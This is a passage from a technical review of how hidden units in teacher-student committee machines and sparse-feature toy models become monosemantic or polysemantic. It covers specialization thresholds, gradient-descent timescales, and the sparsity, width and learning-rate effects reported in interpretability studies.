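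Students with a width near the theoretical effective width followed both error laws. With the most data, the error fell more slowly than 1/P because ADAM left about 5% of the weakest features unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that ADAM has the same kind of threshold as the ideal learner, but at a higher value of λ. For a cubic unit, the single-feature problem is equivalent to one with a known gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms find. The unlearned features could also result from the learning rate or the number of passes, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Students with trainable output weights got stuck in local minima less often than students with output weights fixed at the teacher's values.

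Nguyen and Barbier present the derivation as heuristic, and these steps lack a proof:

- They assume that the errors in the other features' contributions are Gaussian and independent from one example to the next.
- They assume that the overlap of each student unit with its own teacher unit settles on one value, and that its overlaps with all other teacher units are small. They prove the smallness of the other overlaps only for equal output weights.
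- In some cases the equations have several solutions. Nguyen and Barbier choose between them with a formula that they call an educated guess.

Monte Carlo simulations agree with the predicted overlaps and errors for every kind of output weight tested. But the sampler started with the learnable units set to the teacher's values, so these tests do not check the effective width. Because the theory assumes that student units barely overlap with the wrong teacher units, it predicts when a unit becomes monosemantic but cannot explain why units do not mix features. The scaling of the effective width is probably more robust than the exact thresholds, because earlier work cited by Nguyen and Barbier found the same exponents for narrower networks and other activation functions.

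### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers, the first layer's units usually differ in importance even if the final output weights are all equal. A first-layer unit affects the output through all the second-layer units it feeds into, each with its own random weight, and by the central limit theorem the sum of these effects follows a Gaussian distribution. Barbier and colleagues therefore find that units in the same layer specialize at different amounts of data. Specialization starts in the first layer and moves towards the output, and deeper teachers need more data.

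Two layers also allow a new way of learning the function before the units. For activations such as tanh, which have a linear part but no quadratic part, the student can learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix. The second layer's units then respond to the right linear combinations of the inputs, while the first layer's units match no teacher unit. A researcher who examined only the first layer would find no features, even though the network had learned something about the second layer's units.

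If the activation has neither a linear nor a quadratic part, the student can't learn this way. Nguyen and Barbier find that it learns nothing until P is of the order of the number of first-layer weights, whatever the output weights. The overlaps of the whole first layer and of the strongest second-layer units then jump together. Neither layer can specialize alone, because second-layer features are defined in terms of first-layer units, and the labels contain information about the first layer only through the second. With more data, further second-layer units specialize one by one, following the single-layer law with N replaced by the width of the first layer. The error falls as 1/P for every choice of output weights, because the first layer's weights now dominate the error. This extension starts from the heuristic formula of Barbier and colleagues and agrees with Monte Carlo simulations.

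## Gradient descent in networks as wide as their input

Barbier and colleagues calculated how much data makes aligned units the best explanation of a fixed data set. Zhou and colleagues asked how long ordinary gradient descent takes to produce aligned units when K grows in proportion to N. Their teacher and student have the same number of units, the same activation function and equal, fixed output weights. The teacher's weights are independent Gaussian numbers and its labels are noiseless. Each training step uses one fresh example, which is close to how developers train large language models, where most inputs occur only once or twice. The step then rescales the student's whole weight matrix to its original length.

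At fixed K, Saad and Solla's differential equations track every overlap. With K = 1,000, this would mean a million overlaps between student and teacher units and about half a million between student units. Zhou and colleagues instead track the distribution of the overlaps, through the sum of the overlaps, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. The error depends only on these sums.

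### The bulk of small overlaps

The overlap of a student unit with a teacher unit is a sum of N products, one for each input. With random starting weights, the overlaps are Gaussian by the central limit theorem, with mean zero and a typical size of 1/√N. A histogram of all K² overlaps is a single bell curve, which Zhou and colleagues call the Gaussian bulk.

Early training changes the bulk without breaking it up. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher, which takes on the order of N/η examples, where η is the learning rate. It then learns the quadratic part, which takes on the order of N²/η. Both parts depend on all the units together, so the student can learn them through tiny changes to many overlaps. By the end of the quadratic stage, the student's weight vectors are a rotated mixture of the teacher's, as in the universal phase of the ideal learner. For K = N = 1,000, the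 typical overlap has grown only from 0.032 to 0.045, so a single teacher unit accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a student unit's potential.

The exact equations for the sums are coupled, so the sum of squares depends on products of three or more overlaps, and so on without end. Zhou and colleagues cut off this chain by assuming that any small group of overlaps is jointly Gaussian, an approximation called Gaussian closure. For Gaussian numbers, the average of any product follows from their means and covariances. The sums of first powers and of squares therefore determine everything else, and the student's progress reduces to a few equations. For the linear part, for example, the sum of the student–teacher overlaps (divided by K) obeys

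Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + (2ημ_1²/N) · [Q_teacher − Q(t)],

where Q_teacher is the same sum for the teacher's overlaps with itself. The gap closes exponentially, by a factor of e every N/(2ημ_1²) examples. This equation does not even need the Gaussian assumption, which enters only with the quadratic part.

In simulations with K = 400 and N = 100, the predicted error closely matched the measured error until the student had learned the quadratic part. For an activation function with only linear and quadratic parts, the equations described the whole run, down to zero error. With ReLU, ELU (a smooth variant of ReLU that goes slightly negative) and tanh, the error stopped at a plateau.

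On this plateau, the student's cubic and higher parts are as large as the teacher's but unrelated to them, so both add to the error. For ReLU units, ε_g is 1/4 − 3/(4π) ≈ 0.011, the same value Afanah and Rosenow found for K = M = N. For tanh units, which have no quadratic part, the plateau begins as soon as the student has learned the teacher's linear part.

During specialization, some overlaps become much larger than a Gaussian distribution of this width would produce, and they appear as outliers from the bulk of the histogram. Only about K of the K² overlaps can leave the bulk, one for each student unit. They change the error because the cubic and higher sums are almost zero in the bulk, while K overlaps close to 1 make these sums large. Gaussian closure fails at this point, and Zhou and colleagues found no similarly small set of equations for the transition itself.

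### How long specialization takes

They could still estimate when it begins, by following the largest overlap of one student unit. The argument has three steps.

The first step is the starting value. On the plateau, each student unit has K overlaps drawn from the bulk, and the largest of K Gaussian numbers exceeds their typical size by a factor of about √(2 log K). The largest overlap therefore starts at

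ω_0 ≈ √(2q · log K / K),

where q is the sum of the squared student–teacher overlaps divided by K, about 2 for ReLU units when K = N. For K = 1,000, this gives ω_0 ≈ 0.17. The unit's favourite teacher unit accounts for less than 3% of the variation in its potential, and only chance decided which teacher unit that is.

The second step is the growth of this overlap. The linear and quadratic parts of the error are gone, so they no longer pull on the weights. What remains is the first nonzero Hermite component of order r ≥ 3. Its contribution to the error falls in proportion to ω^r, and the slope of ω^r is proportional to ω^(r−1). With c_r = μ_r²/r! as the strength of the component, the average growth per example is

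dω/dt = (2rηc_r / KN) · ω^(r−1).

Solving this equation from ω_0 up to a fixed overlap such as 0.5 gives, for large K,

t ≈ KN / [2r(r − 2) · ηc_r · ω_0^(r−2)].

Small overlaps grow extremely slowly. When r = 4, three quarters of this time passes before the overlap has merely doubled. At fixed K, by contrast, differences between units grow exponentially on the plateau, which therefore lasts only of order N log N examples. Inserting ω_0 gives the time at a fixed learning rate,

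K^(1+r/2) / (log K)^((r−2)/2), up to a constant.

The third step adds the noise of single examples. Each example pushes the weights in a partly random direction and lengthens them, and the rescaling afterwards shrinks every overlap a little. This shrinkage is proportional to ω, whereas the growth is proportional to ω^(r−1), so for a small enough overlap the shrinkage wins. The learning rate must therefore stay below

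η_c ≈ r · ω_0^(r−2) / (2a),

where a is the average squared slope of the activation function. This limit falls as the network gets larger. Training at a fixed fraction of it brings in the factor ω_0^(r−2) a second time, and the number of examples becomes

K^r / (log K)^(r−2), up to a constant.

The value of r is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero. The table shows how many times more examples a student needs when K and N both double, ignoring logarithmic factors.

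| Activation | r | Fixed learning rate | Learning rate lowered with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | 5.7 | 8 |
| ReLU | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 units, the logarithms reduce the last column to about 7.2 and 12.9.

With a single teacher unit, gradient descent would need on the order of N^(r−1) examples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The wide network needs K times as many because each student unit contributes little to the output and has to align with its teacher unit among the K teacher units, whose outputs are not labelled separately.

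The second step is unproven because, for a typical overlap, the effects of all the other units are as large as the driving term and could in principle cancel it. Zhou and colleagues assume that the growth stays within constant factors of the formula, and they confirmed this in simulations.

They also tested the predicted time directly, in networks with K = N up to 560 and a fixed learning rate of 0.1. They defined the onset as the step at which the best matching of student to teacher units had improved by 0.1 over its plateau value. For r = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the onset followed the law for a fixed learning rate. The plotted runs used polynomial activation functions with linear, quadratic and one higher part, so they are a cleaner test of the dependence on r than of tanh or ReLU.

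### Quadratic shielding

These runs specialized at the predicted time even where the noise should have prevented it. For the polynomial with r = 4, the formula for η_c gives about 0.045 at K = 560, less than half the learning rate that Zhou and colleagues used. They attribute the difference to an effect they call quadratic shielding.

Most of the noise comes from the parts of the function that the student has already learned. The student's error on a given example is not zero, and gradient descent responds by adjusting the linear and quadratic parts as well as the higher ones. These adjustments cancel on average, but each one disturbs the weights. If a disturbance changes the linear or quadratic part, training corrects it within about N²/η examples. Specialization takes far longer, so only disturbances that leave both parts unchanged can accumulate over that time, and these are much weaker.

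If the weights stay exactly on the set where the linear and quadratic parts are correct, the variance of the noise is proportional to c_r² instead of c_r. The highest usable learning rate then rises by a factor of about a/c_r, and the time to specialization at that rate falls by the same factor. For ReLU, a is 1/2 and c_4 is 0.0066, so the student needs about 75 times fewer examples at every size. The exponent of K does not change, so a ReLU student still needs about 16 times as many examples when its width and input dimension double.

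Gradient descent doesn't keep the weights on this set after every example, so the confinement is an assumption. To test it, Zhou and colleagues trained 16 students with K = N = 100 on the same teacher, from the same point on the plateau but with different examples, and measured how quickly their overlaps drifted apart. The drift grew in proportion to c_r over periods shorter than the time needed to relearn the quadratic part, but over longer periods it grew in proportion to c_r², as the confinement predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism at one network size. The factor of 75 also assumes that the confined student's overlaps grow at the same rate as before.

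### Three ways to specialize

The sign of ω^(r−1) determines whether a student unit can specialize in the wrong direction. If r is even, the growth term has the same sign as the overlap, so negative overlaps become more negative. If r is odd, the term is always positive, so negative overlaps move toward zero. Zhou and colleagues observed three distinct patterns in networks with K = 200 and N = 50.

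**ReLU-like units** (ReLU, GELU, softplus and others) have activations that are the sum of a linear function and an even function. Each student unit follows its largest overlap in absolute value, so some align with a teacher unit and others point in the opposite direction to one. The histogram therefore has outliers on both sides. The equations for the late stage of training preserve the signs of these overlaps, so the proportion of positive and negative ones depends on the starting weights and the earlier dynamics.

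**Tanh-like units** (tanh, erf and softsign) have only odd parts. Their student units align with the correct sign, but during the transition some pairs of student units point in opposite directions, so their outputs cancel and the pair temporarily contributes nothing to the network's output. This can lower the error, presumably because the pair also stops contributing wrong cubic parts. The pairs later separate, and every student unit aligns with its own teacher unit.

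**ELU-like units** have both even and odd parts. The cubic part usually drives the transition, so the units align without sign errors or cancelling pairs. Several student units may at first align with the same teacher unit. If each student unit aligned with a teacher unit independently at random, about 37% of the teacher units would initially have no student unit aligned with them.

Zhou and colleagues call the teacher's units features. In those terms, two of these patterns give monosemantic units in a network that still makes errors. In the first, two ELU-like student units copy the same teacher unit, which leaves another teacher unit without a copy until the student's units are later reassigned. In the second, a reversed ReLU unit is tied to one teacher unit, and the student cannot turn it around when the output weights are fixed. The lasting error can be small, as in the reversed state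 at equilibrium. The cancelling tanh pairs are different because their units need not resemble any teacher unit.

### Refinement

After each student unit has settled on a teacher unit, the matched overlaps R grow towards their final values. If all of them are equal, each Hermite component of order ℓ ≥ 3 changes R at a rate proportional to

R^(ℓ−1) · (1 − R²).

The rate is positive for a cubic part, so R rises to 1. For a quartic part, the rate has the sign of R, so R goes to 1 or −1. At a fixed learning rate, this stage takes on the order of K² examples, far fewer than the plateau, so the units stay mixed for most of training before becoming pure.

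Even when the student is perfect, the remaining overlaps stay in a Gaussian bulk of size about 1/√K because the teacher's random vectors are not exactly perpendicular. A perfect copy of one of them has the same small overlaps with the others as the original does, so these overlaps are not a sign of leftover mixing.

Zhou and colleagues could describe a complete training run with five numbers if they started the student near the teacher, with each student unit already paired with a teacher unit. They call this initial alignment small, but the run they show begins with an overlap of about 0.89 between paired units. The agreement between theory and simulation in this run therefore tests the late stage of training and gives little evidence about how a small advantage grows.

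### More examples than the ideal learner needs

For the ideal learner, aligned units become the best solution at a fixed number of examples per weight, so P is of order N². Gradient descent on fresh examples needs a number per weight that keeps growing with the network. The formulas above give rough figures for a ReLU student with K = N = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Stage | Examples | Examples per weight |
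|---|---|---|
| Linear part | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic part | 16 million | 16 |
| Specialization begins | 3.4 billion | 3,400 |

The last row assumes that the growth equation holds exactly, so it could easily be off by a factor of several. In the simulations of Barbier and colleagues with ReLU units, the aligned state was already better at six examples per weight. At this size, the student's units would thus begin to separate only after gradient descent had used hundreds of times more data than an ideal learner needs, and this ratio grows almost in proportion to K. A student stopped after a billion examples would have only polysemantic units, even though it had trained on many times more data than is needed to determine the teacher's units.

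This seems more optimistic than Barbier and colleagues' result that standard training needs time exponential in N to specialize. But they reused a fixed data set of order N² examples, while Zhou and colleagues draw a new example at every step. Under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, a polynomial number of steps is enough, provided that the number of examples exceeds N² by a polynomial factor. Neither result shows whether an efficient algorithm could find the aligned units with data of order N².

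Reusing examples might change the exponents. Earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found that two-layer networks can learn some directions, including some with r > 2, much more easily when they see examples more than once. The order r may then no longer be the right measure of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues leave this case open.

The fixed, equal output weights make every teacher unit equally important. With unequal weights, gradient descent may find the strongest units first, as the ideal learner does. Trainable output weights would let a student rescale or switch off units, which the present equations cannot describe. Because the inputs are Gaussian and unstructured, only the cubic and higher parts of the teacher units' responses distinguish the units, which makes the plateau so long.

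## Sparse features: what controls selectivity in the superposition toy models

Every input to the committee machine contains some signal for every teacher unit. Interpretability researchers have instead studied selective units in small networks where each input contains only a few of many possible features. They choose the features, train the network and check how many features each hidden unit responds to. A theory of monosemantic units should reproduce their findings, so these toy models are a test for the committee machine.

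Features take the place of teacher units here, so let M be the number of features and let K again be the number of hidden units. Each feature is present with probability p, and when present, its strength is a random number, usually between 0 and 1. Sparse features have a small p.

### Rarer features, more mixed units

Elhage and colleagues started this work in 2022 with networks that reproduce their input through a narrow hidden layer. In the version with ReLU hidden units,

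h = ReLU(Wx),  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The input x has one entry per feature, W holds the weights, and b is a vector of biases. The loss multiplies the error on feature i by 0.75^i, so earlier features matter more. The experiment used M = 10 features, K = 5 units and an unlimited supply of examples. Such small networks are hard to train, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each value of p and kept the one with the lowest loss.

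| p | Units with one feature each | Units that share features | Features in the shared units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The shared units use simple codes. In the second row, one feature raises both units, and each of the other two raises one unit and lowers the other. In the last row, each feature corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs of five units.

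Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness of this network. Copying the input doesn't require a ReLU, so training tends to bypass it where possible, for example by producing large positive biases. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With M = 100, K = 40 and strengths between −1 and 1, all units were monosemantic at p = 1 and p = 0.3. At p = 0.03, a few units were highly polysemantic and represented the least important features, while the rest stayed mostly monosemantic. At p = 0.001, all units were highly polysemantic.

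The network at p = 0.03 resembles the narrow erf student, in which every unit but one copies a teacher unit and the last averages the remaining teacher units. Lowering p further makes the pure units mixed as well, but nothing in the committee machine corresponds to this change.

Many units in the absolute-value networks have one large weight and several small ones. Their strongest activity almost always indicates the feature with the large weight, but weaker activity can come from others. In one arrangement, the interference between features is uneven. A unit reads one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and its output weights for them are 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is present with strength 1, the output for the second is wrongly 4, while the reverse error is only 1/4. Another unit pushes the large false output below zero, where the final ReLU removes it.

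The case of a single hidden unit shows why rare features can share a unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a ReLU readout can recover two sparse features from one dimension almost perfectly, while a linear readout loses at least half of each feature's variance. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability p, with a strength uniform on [0, 1] when present. Store both features as h = x_1 − x_2 and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The result is exact if only one feature is present. If both are, each output is too small by the lesser of the two strengths, which gives an expected squared error of p²/3. If the unit instead stores only the first feature and the second is always guessed at its average, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7.

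If the second feature's error counts only I times as much as the first's, the threshold becomes p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is about 0.16 for I = 0.1 and 0.02 for I = 0.01. Sharing harms both features equally, so it pays to put an unimportant feature into an important feature's unit only if both are very rare. This fits the pure units that the most important features keep in the absolute-value network. (The unit in this example can be negative. A ReLU unit can't, which is why the ReLU networks spread their codes over several units.)

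Recent work has mostly confirmed the role of sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the comparison for 20 hidden dimensions and 20 to 160 equally important features. With more features per dimension, most of them began to overlap at lower sparsity. With 20 features no overlap is necessary, yet in the first set of runs 8% of the features appeared to overlap at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01, because the networks had not trained for long enough. This mistake is easy to make with sparse features, since at p = 0.01 about four in five of these inputs contain no feature at all. The measure concerns feature directions rather than units, but the problem resembles the committee machine's plateau, where mixed units are also a sign of unfinished training. For the simplest of these networks, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026)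 aims to replace simulations with guarantees on how much superposition lowers the loss.

### Equal loss, different units

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, the network has more units than features, so each feature can have its own unit. A fixed random projection compresses M = 512 features into N = 64 inputs, and the network has to recover the features with K = 1,024 ReLU units. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight features on average. The researchers fed the network one feature at a time and divided each unit's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

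Networks trained with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic units but reached the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the remaining four had units that narrowly missed the criterion. About half of the units were monosemantic. When a feature had two monosemantic units, the pair distinguished a feature that was probably real from one that was probably interference, so the units were not redundant copies like the several units that copy one teacher unit in wide erf students. Even in the most monosemantic networks, about 64 units responded to most features and together computed a linear correction to the output.

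The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation shows the effect of a negative bias. If the projected feature directions have length one and a unit's weight vector points along one of them, that feature contributes up to 1 to the unit's potential. Random directions in 64 dimensions overlap by about 1/8, so the other features together add noise of about 0.2. A bias of −0.4 would keep the unit inactive on all but a few per cent of the inputs without its feature.

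The researchers used this to steer training. They started all biases near −1, so low that no unit was active and learning could not begin. A slight weight decay on the biases then raised them until the units became active, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way found highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate, with a slightly lower loss.

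The competing states of the sigmoidal committee machine have clearly different errors, but here the loss does not favour monosemantic units over polysemantic ones. The closest counterparts to this case are the reversed state of the ReLU machine, whose error is nearly that of the specialized state, and the rotated students of quadratic networks, which have zero error. The learning rate also seems to have opposite effects in the two settings. Ahr and colleagues found that among committee students with the same training error, large learning rates favoured strongly correlated units.

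The researchers weakly believe that their solutions are separate local minima, because the number of monosemantic units barely changed once the loss had levelled off. When some features were much rarer than others, the number kept rising as the networks slowly learned rare features that hardly affect the loss. Loss did differ between solutions in a second task, which required computing absolute values. The more monosemantic networks had a lower loss there, and a negative starting bias was not enough to make networks monosemantic without a high learning rate or low weight decay.

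In these networks, the input is already compressed, and more frequent features are harder to separate. Units mix more once the average input contains more than 64 features, which happens when p exceeds 1/8. Sparsity has the reverse effect in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, where units are scarce and rarer features lead to more mixing. Sparse features therefore make units polysemantic only when the number of units is the constraint.

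### Single examples or general features

Both of these studies used unlimited data, so they can't show how the units depend on the number of examples P. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network on fixed data sets of different sizes. The network had two linear hidden units and a ReLU output. Its inputs had M = 10,000 features with p = 0.001 and were scaled to length one.

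With few training examples, the feature directions look disordered, but the examples' hidden vectors form a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network has memorized the examples and represents each one as if it were a feature. An input contains about ten of the 10,000 features, so two examples share a feature only about 1% of the time and rarely interfere. With about 5,000 examples or more, five features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the rest. Between these regimes, the network fits neither description well, and its error on new inputs rises to a peak before it falls.

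Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, repeated the experiment. He found the same regimes, but the pentagon appeared only at 20,000 examples, a difference that neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain. Changing the weight decay did not move the threshold at which general features appear. When he varied p, they appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, so the threshold was P ≈ 10/p. This rule held less well with more hidden units.

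This is the closest match in the toy models to a transition in α, but the amount of data has to be measured differently. Every example in a committee machine contains information about every teacher unit, so examples per weight is the right measure. In the toy models, an example without a given rare feature contains almost no information about it, so the threshold depends on how often each feature occurs. The network above has 20,000 weights and represented general features from α = 0.25, but by Jermyn's rule it would need ten times as many examples if its features were ten times rarer.

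The state before the transition also differs. With little data, a committee student at high temperature learns the linear part that all teacher units share, while this network memorizes. The memorization state that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found at low temperature is a better counterpart.

Because the hidden units are linear, their axes are arbitrary, so the experiment shows what the network represents but not how selective its units are. Marius Hobbhahn found the same peak in the error after adding a ReLU between the layers, but that doesn't show whether the units became selective.

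### Units that mix features by chance

Polysemantic units can also arise when there are enough units and data. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* A research report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a network with linear hidden units, a ReLU output, no biases and a penalty on the total activity of the hidden units. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and K is at least M.

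Feature i has a weight W_ik to each unit k. If interference between features is negligible, the size of a weight changes as

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) · |W_ik| − λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, and the second shrinks all weights equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow and the others decay to zero. As the length ‖W_i‖ approaches one, this threshold rises, until only the largest weight remains. Usually, the unit that happens to have the largest weight at the start ends up representing the feature alone.

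Two features start with the same favourite unit with probability 1/K. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and at least one of them has to give up the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates the two features perfectly and they stay together. There are about M²/2 pairs of features, half of the collisions have opposite signs, and so the expected number of polysemantic units is

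M²/(4K).

For M = 256 this gives 64 polysemantic units at K = 256 and 4 at K = 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula, including the factor of 1/4. K must be on the order of M² to avoid such units. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds the same scale for sparse autoencoders, proving that with at least M² units, each feature very probably has its own unit that starts out strongly aligned with it.

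A reader of the original report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted far fewer polysemantic units if they sometimes did. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but they had not tested the prediction. By the calculation above, sharing a unit increases the loss by p²/3 when features occur independently, so there is some pressure to separate them, but it is very weak for small p. In the published paper, Lecomte and colleagues also report that noise in the units can produce incidental polysemanticity without the penalty.

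Zhou and colleagues found chance collisions in wide committee machines too, but there each student unit grows towards the teacher unit it happens to resemble most, and when units collide, two of them represent the same feature. In the autoencoder, each feature settles on one unit, so a collision leaves one unit representing two features. Incidental polysemanticity also relies on a unit being positive for one feature and negative for the other, which is impossible for a ReLU hidden unit.

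Networks can also mix features systematically. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied small networks that learn logical formulas and found that each feature uses a code of several units. To detect that x_1 and x_2 are both true, every unit in the code computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1). Suppose units 1 and 2 do this for x_1 and x_2, while units 2 and 3 do it for x_3 and x_4. Unit 2 is then polysemantic, although there are three units for two features. If only x_1 and x_3 are true, unit 2 is wrongly active, but units 1 and 3 are silent. Neither code is fully active, so the next layer can ignore the false signal.

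Adler and colleagues observed these codes emerging gradually from random weights during gradient descent. They attribute the loss of accuracy on larger formulas to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer. This mixing is useful because several units provide evidence for each feature, whereas a chance collision brings no benefit. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by what single units respond to. A rotation can make every unit polysemantic while the feature directions stay perpendicular, as in quadratic committee machines.

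### Teachers and students with sparse inputs

No published study appears to solve a committee machine with sparse inputs, where the potentials are no longer Gaussian and the overlaps do not determine the error.

The nearest analysis comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. Their inputs have N = 1,024 features, and feature i occurs with a probability proportional to i^(−a). The teacher multiplies it by i^(−b). The student compresses the input to K dimensions with a fixed random matrix W, applies a trainable K×K matrix B and expands the result again:

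y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias).

The student trains on fresh examples. Without compression (K = N, with no bias or ReLU), each feature's coefficient approaches its target at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency, so the student learns common features first. The error then falls as t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a), where t is training time. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as long. With compression, the exponent was close to 1 for all tested values of a, b and K, so halving the error took about twice as long, until the student reached the limit set by its width. Compression mixes the features, and the student learns them all in parallel.

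Chen and colleagues explain part of the speed-up with a linear approximation but do not derive the exponent 1, which appears only with the ReLU and the bias. Their result contrasts with that of the ideal learner in wide committee machines, which finds the strongest features first. The result can't show whether units specialize, because the hidden layer is linear and its mixture of features is fixed from the start.

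Besides the narrow student, *Sparse Transformer* trains networks with 8,192 units, as many as the sparse teacher block, and allows only a few to be active at once. Some are sparse autoencoders, which receive the block's output and reconstruct it. Others are transcoders, which receive the block's input and predict its output, as a student does. For each teacher unit's output vector, the paper measures the cosine similarity with the closest vector in the trained network. The average was between 0.37 and 0.47 for the autoencoders. For the transcoders, it was at least 1.5 times higher in every configuration, for example 0.66 when four units could be active. Even with enough units and an enforced limit on activity, the transcoders' units only partly matched the teacher's. The experiment did not vary the number of examples, so it does not test for a threshold.

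A short calculation suggests that, in a committee machine with a single summed output, sparse inputs remove nearly all the benefit of selective units. Let two ReLU teacher units each read one feature that is present with probability p and then has a random value between −1 and 1. A single student unit with potential x_1 + x_2 reproduces the sum of their outputs exactly, unless both features are present with opposite signs. Its expected squared error is p²/12, about p/4 times the teacher's mean squared output, or 0.25% at p = 0.01. By contrast, the networks of Elhage and colleagues have a separate output for every feature, so a unit that does not distinguish two features causes an error whenever either is present.

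### The control variables compared

| Variable | Toy models with sparse features | Committee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Rarer features mix more if units are scarce, less if the input is compressed | Absent, since the inputs are dense |
| Width | More units give more monosemantic ones; chance collisions fall as 1/K | Narrow students average; spare units copy, split or switch off |
| Importance | Important features keep their own units longest | Strong teacher units specialize first |
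| Amount of data | General features replace memorized examples after about ten occurrences each | Units specialize above a threshold in α |
| Noise | Can produce mixed units by chance | A higher temperature raises the threshold |
| Learning rate | Higher rates gave more monosemantic units | Sets the speed; too high a rate can prevent specialization |
| Starting weights and biases | Negative biases favour monosemantic units | Set the length of the plateau and can select the final state |
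| Activation function | Little studied | Decides whether specialization is gradual or sudden |

The two sets of models agree best on importance, while sparsity and data are harder to match. The networks of Elhage and colleagues mix features even with unlimited data because they have too few units. Their polysemantic units therefore correspond to those of a narrow student, which must average over teacher units, and not to those of the unspecialized phase. That phase ends with more data, and its counterparts are the networks that had not finished training or had too few examples.

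The effect of noise depends on what it acts on. In the ReLU machine of Afanah and Rosenow, temperature delays specialization but leaves it continuous, and enough data always compensates for the delay. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the noise acts on the hidden units, not the weights. It helps concentrate each feature in one unit, but the same process also locks in accidental sharing of units between features, which more data of the same kind does not undo.

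The committee machine's most distinctive prediction is that the type of transition depends on the activation function, but work on toy models has barely tested this. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* reports similar results for ReLU and GELU, though the committee theory predicts the same type of transition for both. A more informative experiment would compare ReLU with tanh in a network with sparse features while varying the number of examples. If the committee theory carries over, the tanh units should become selective suddenly and might stay mixed long after there are enough examples for selectivity.
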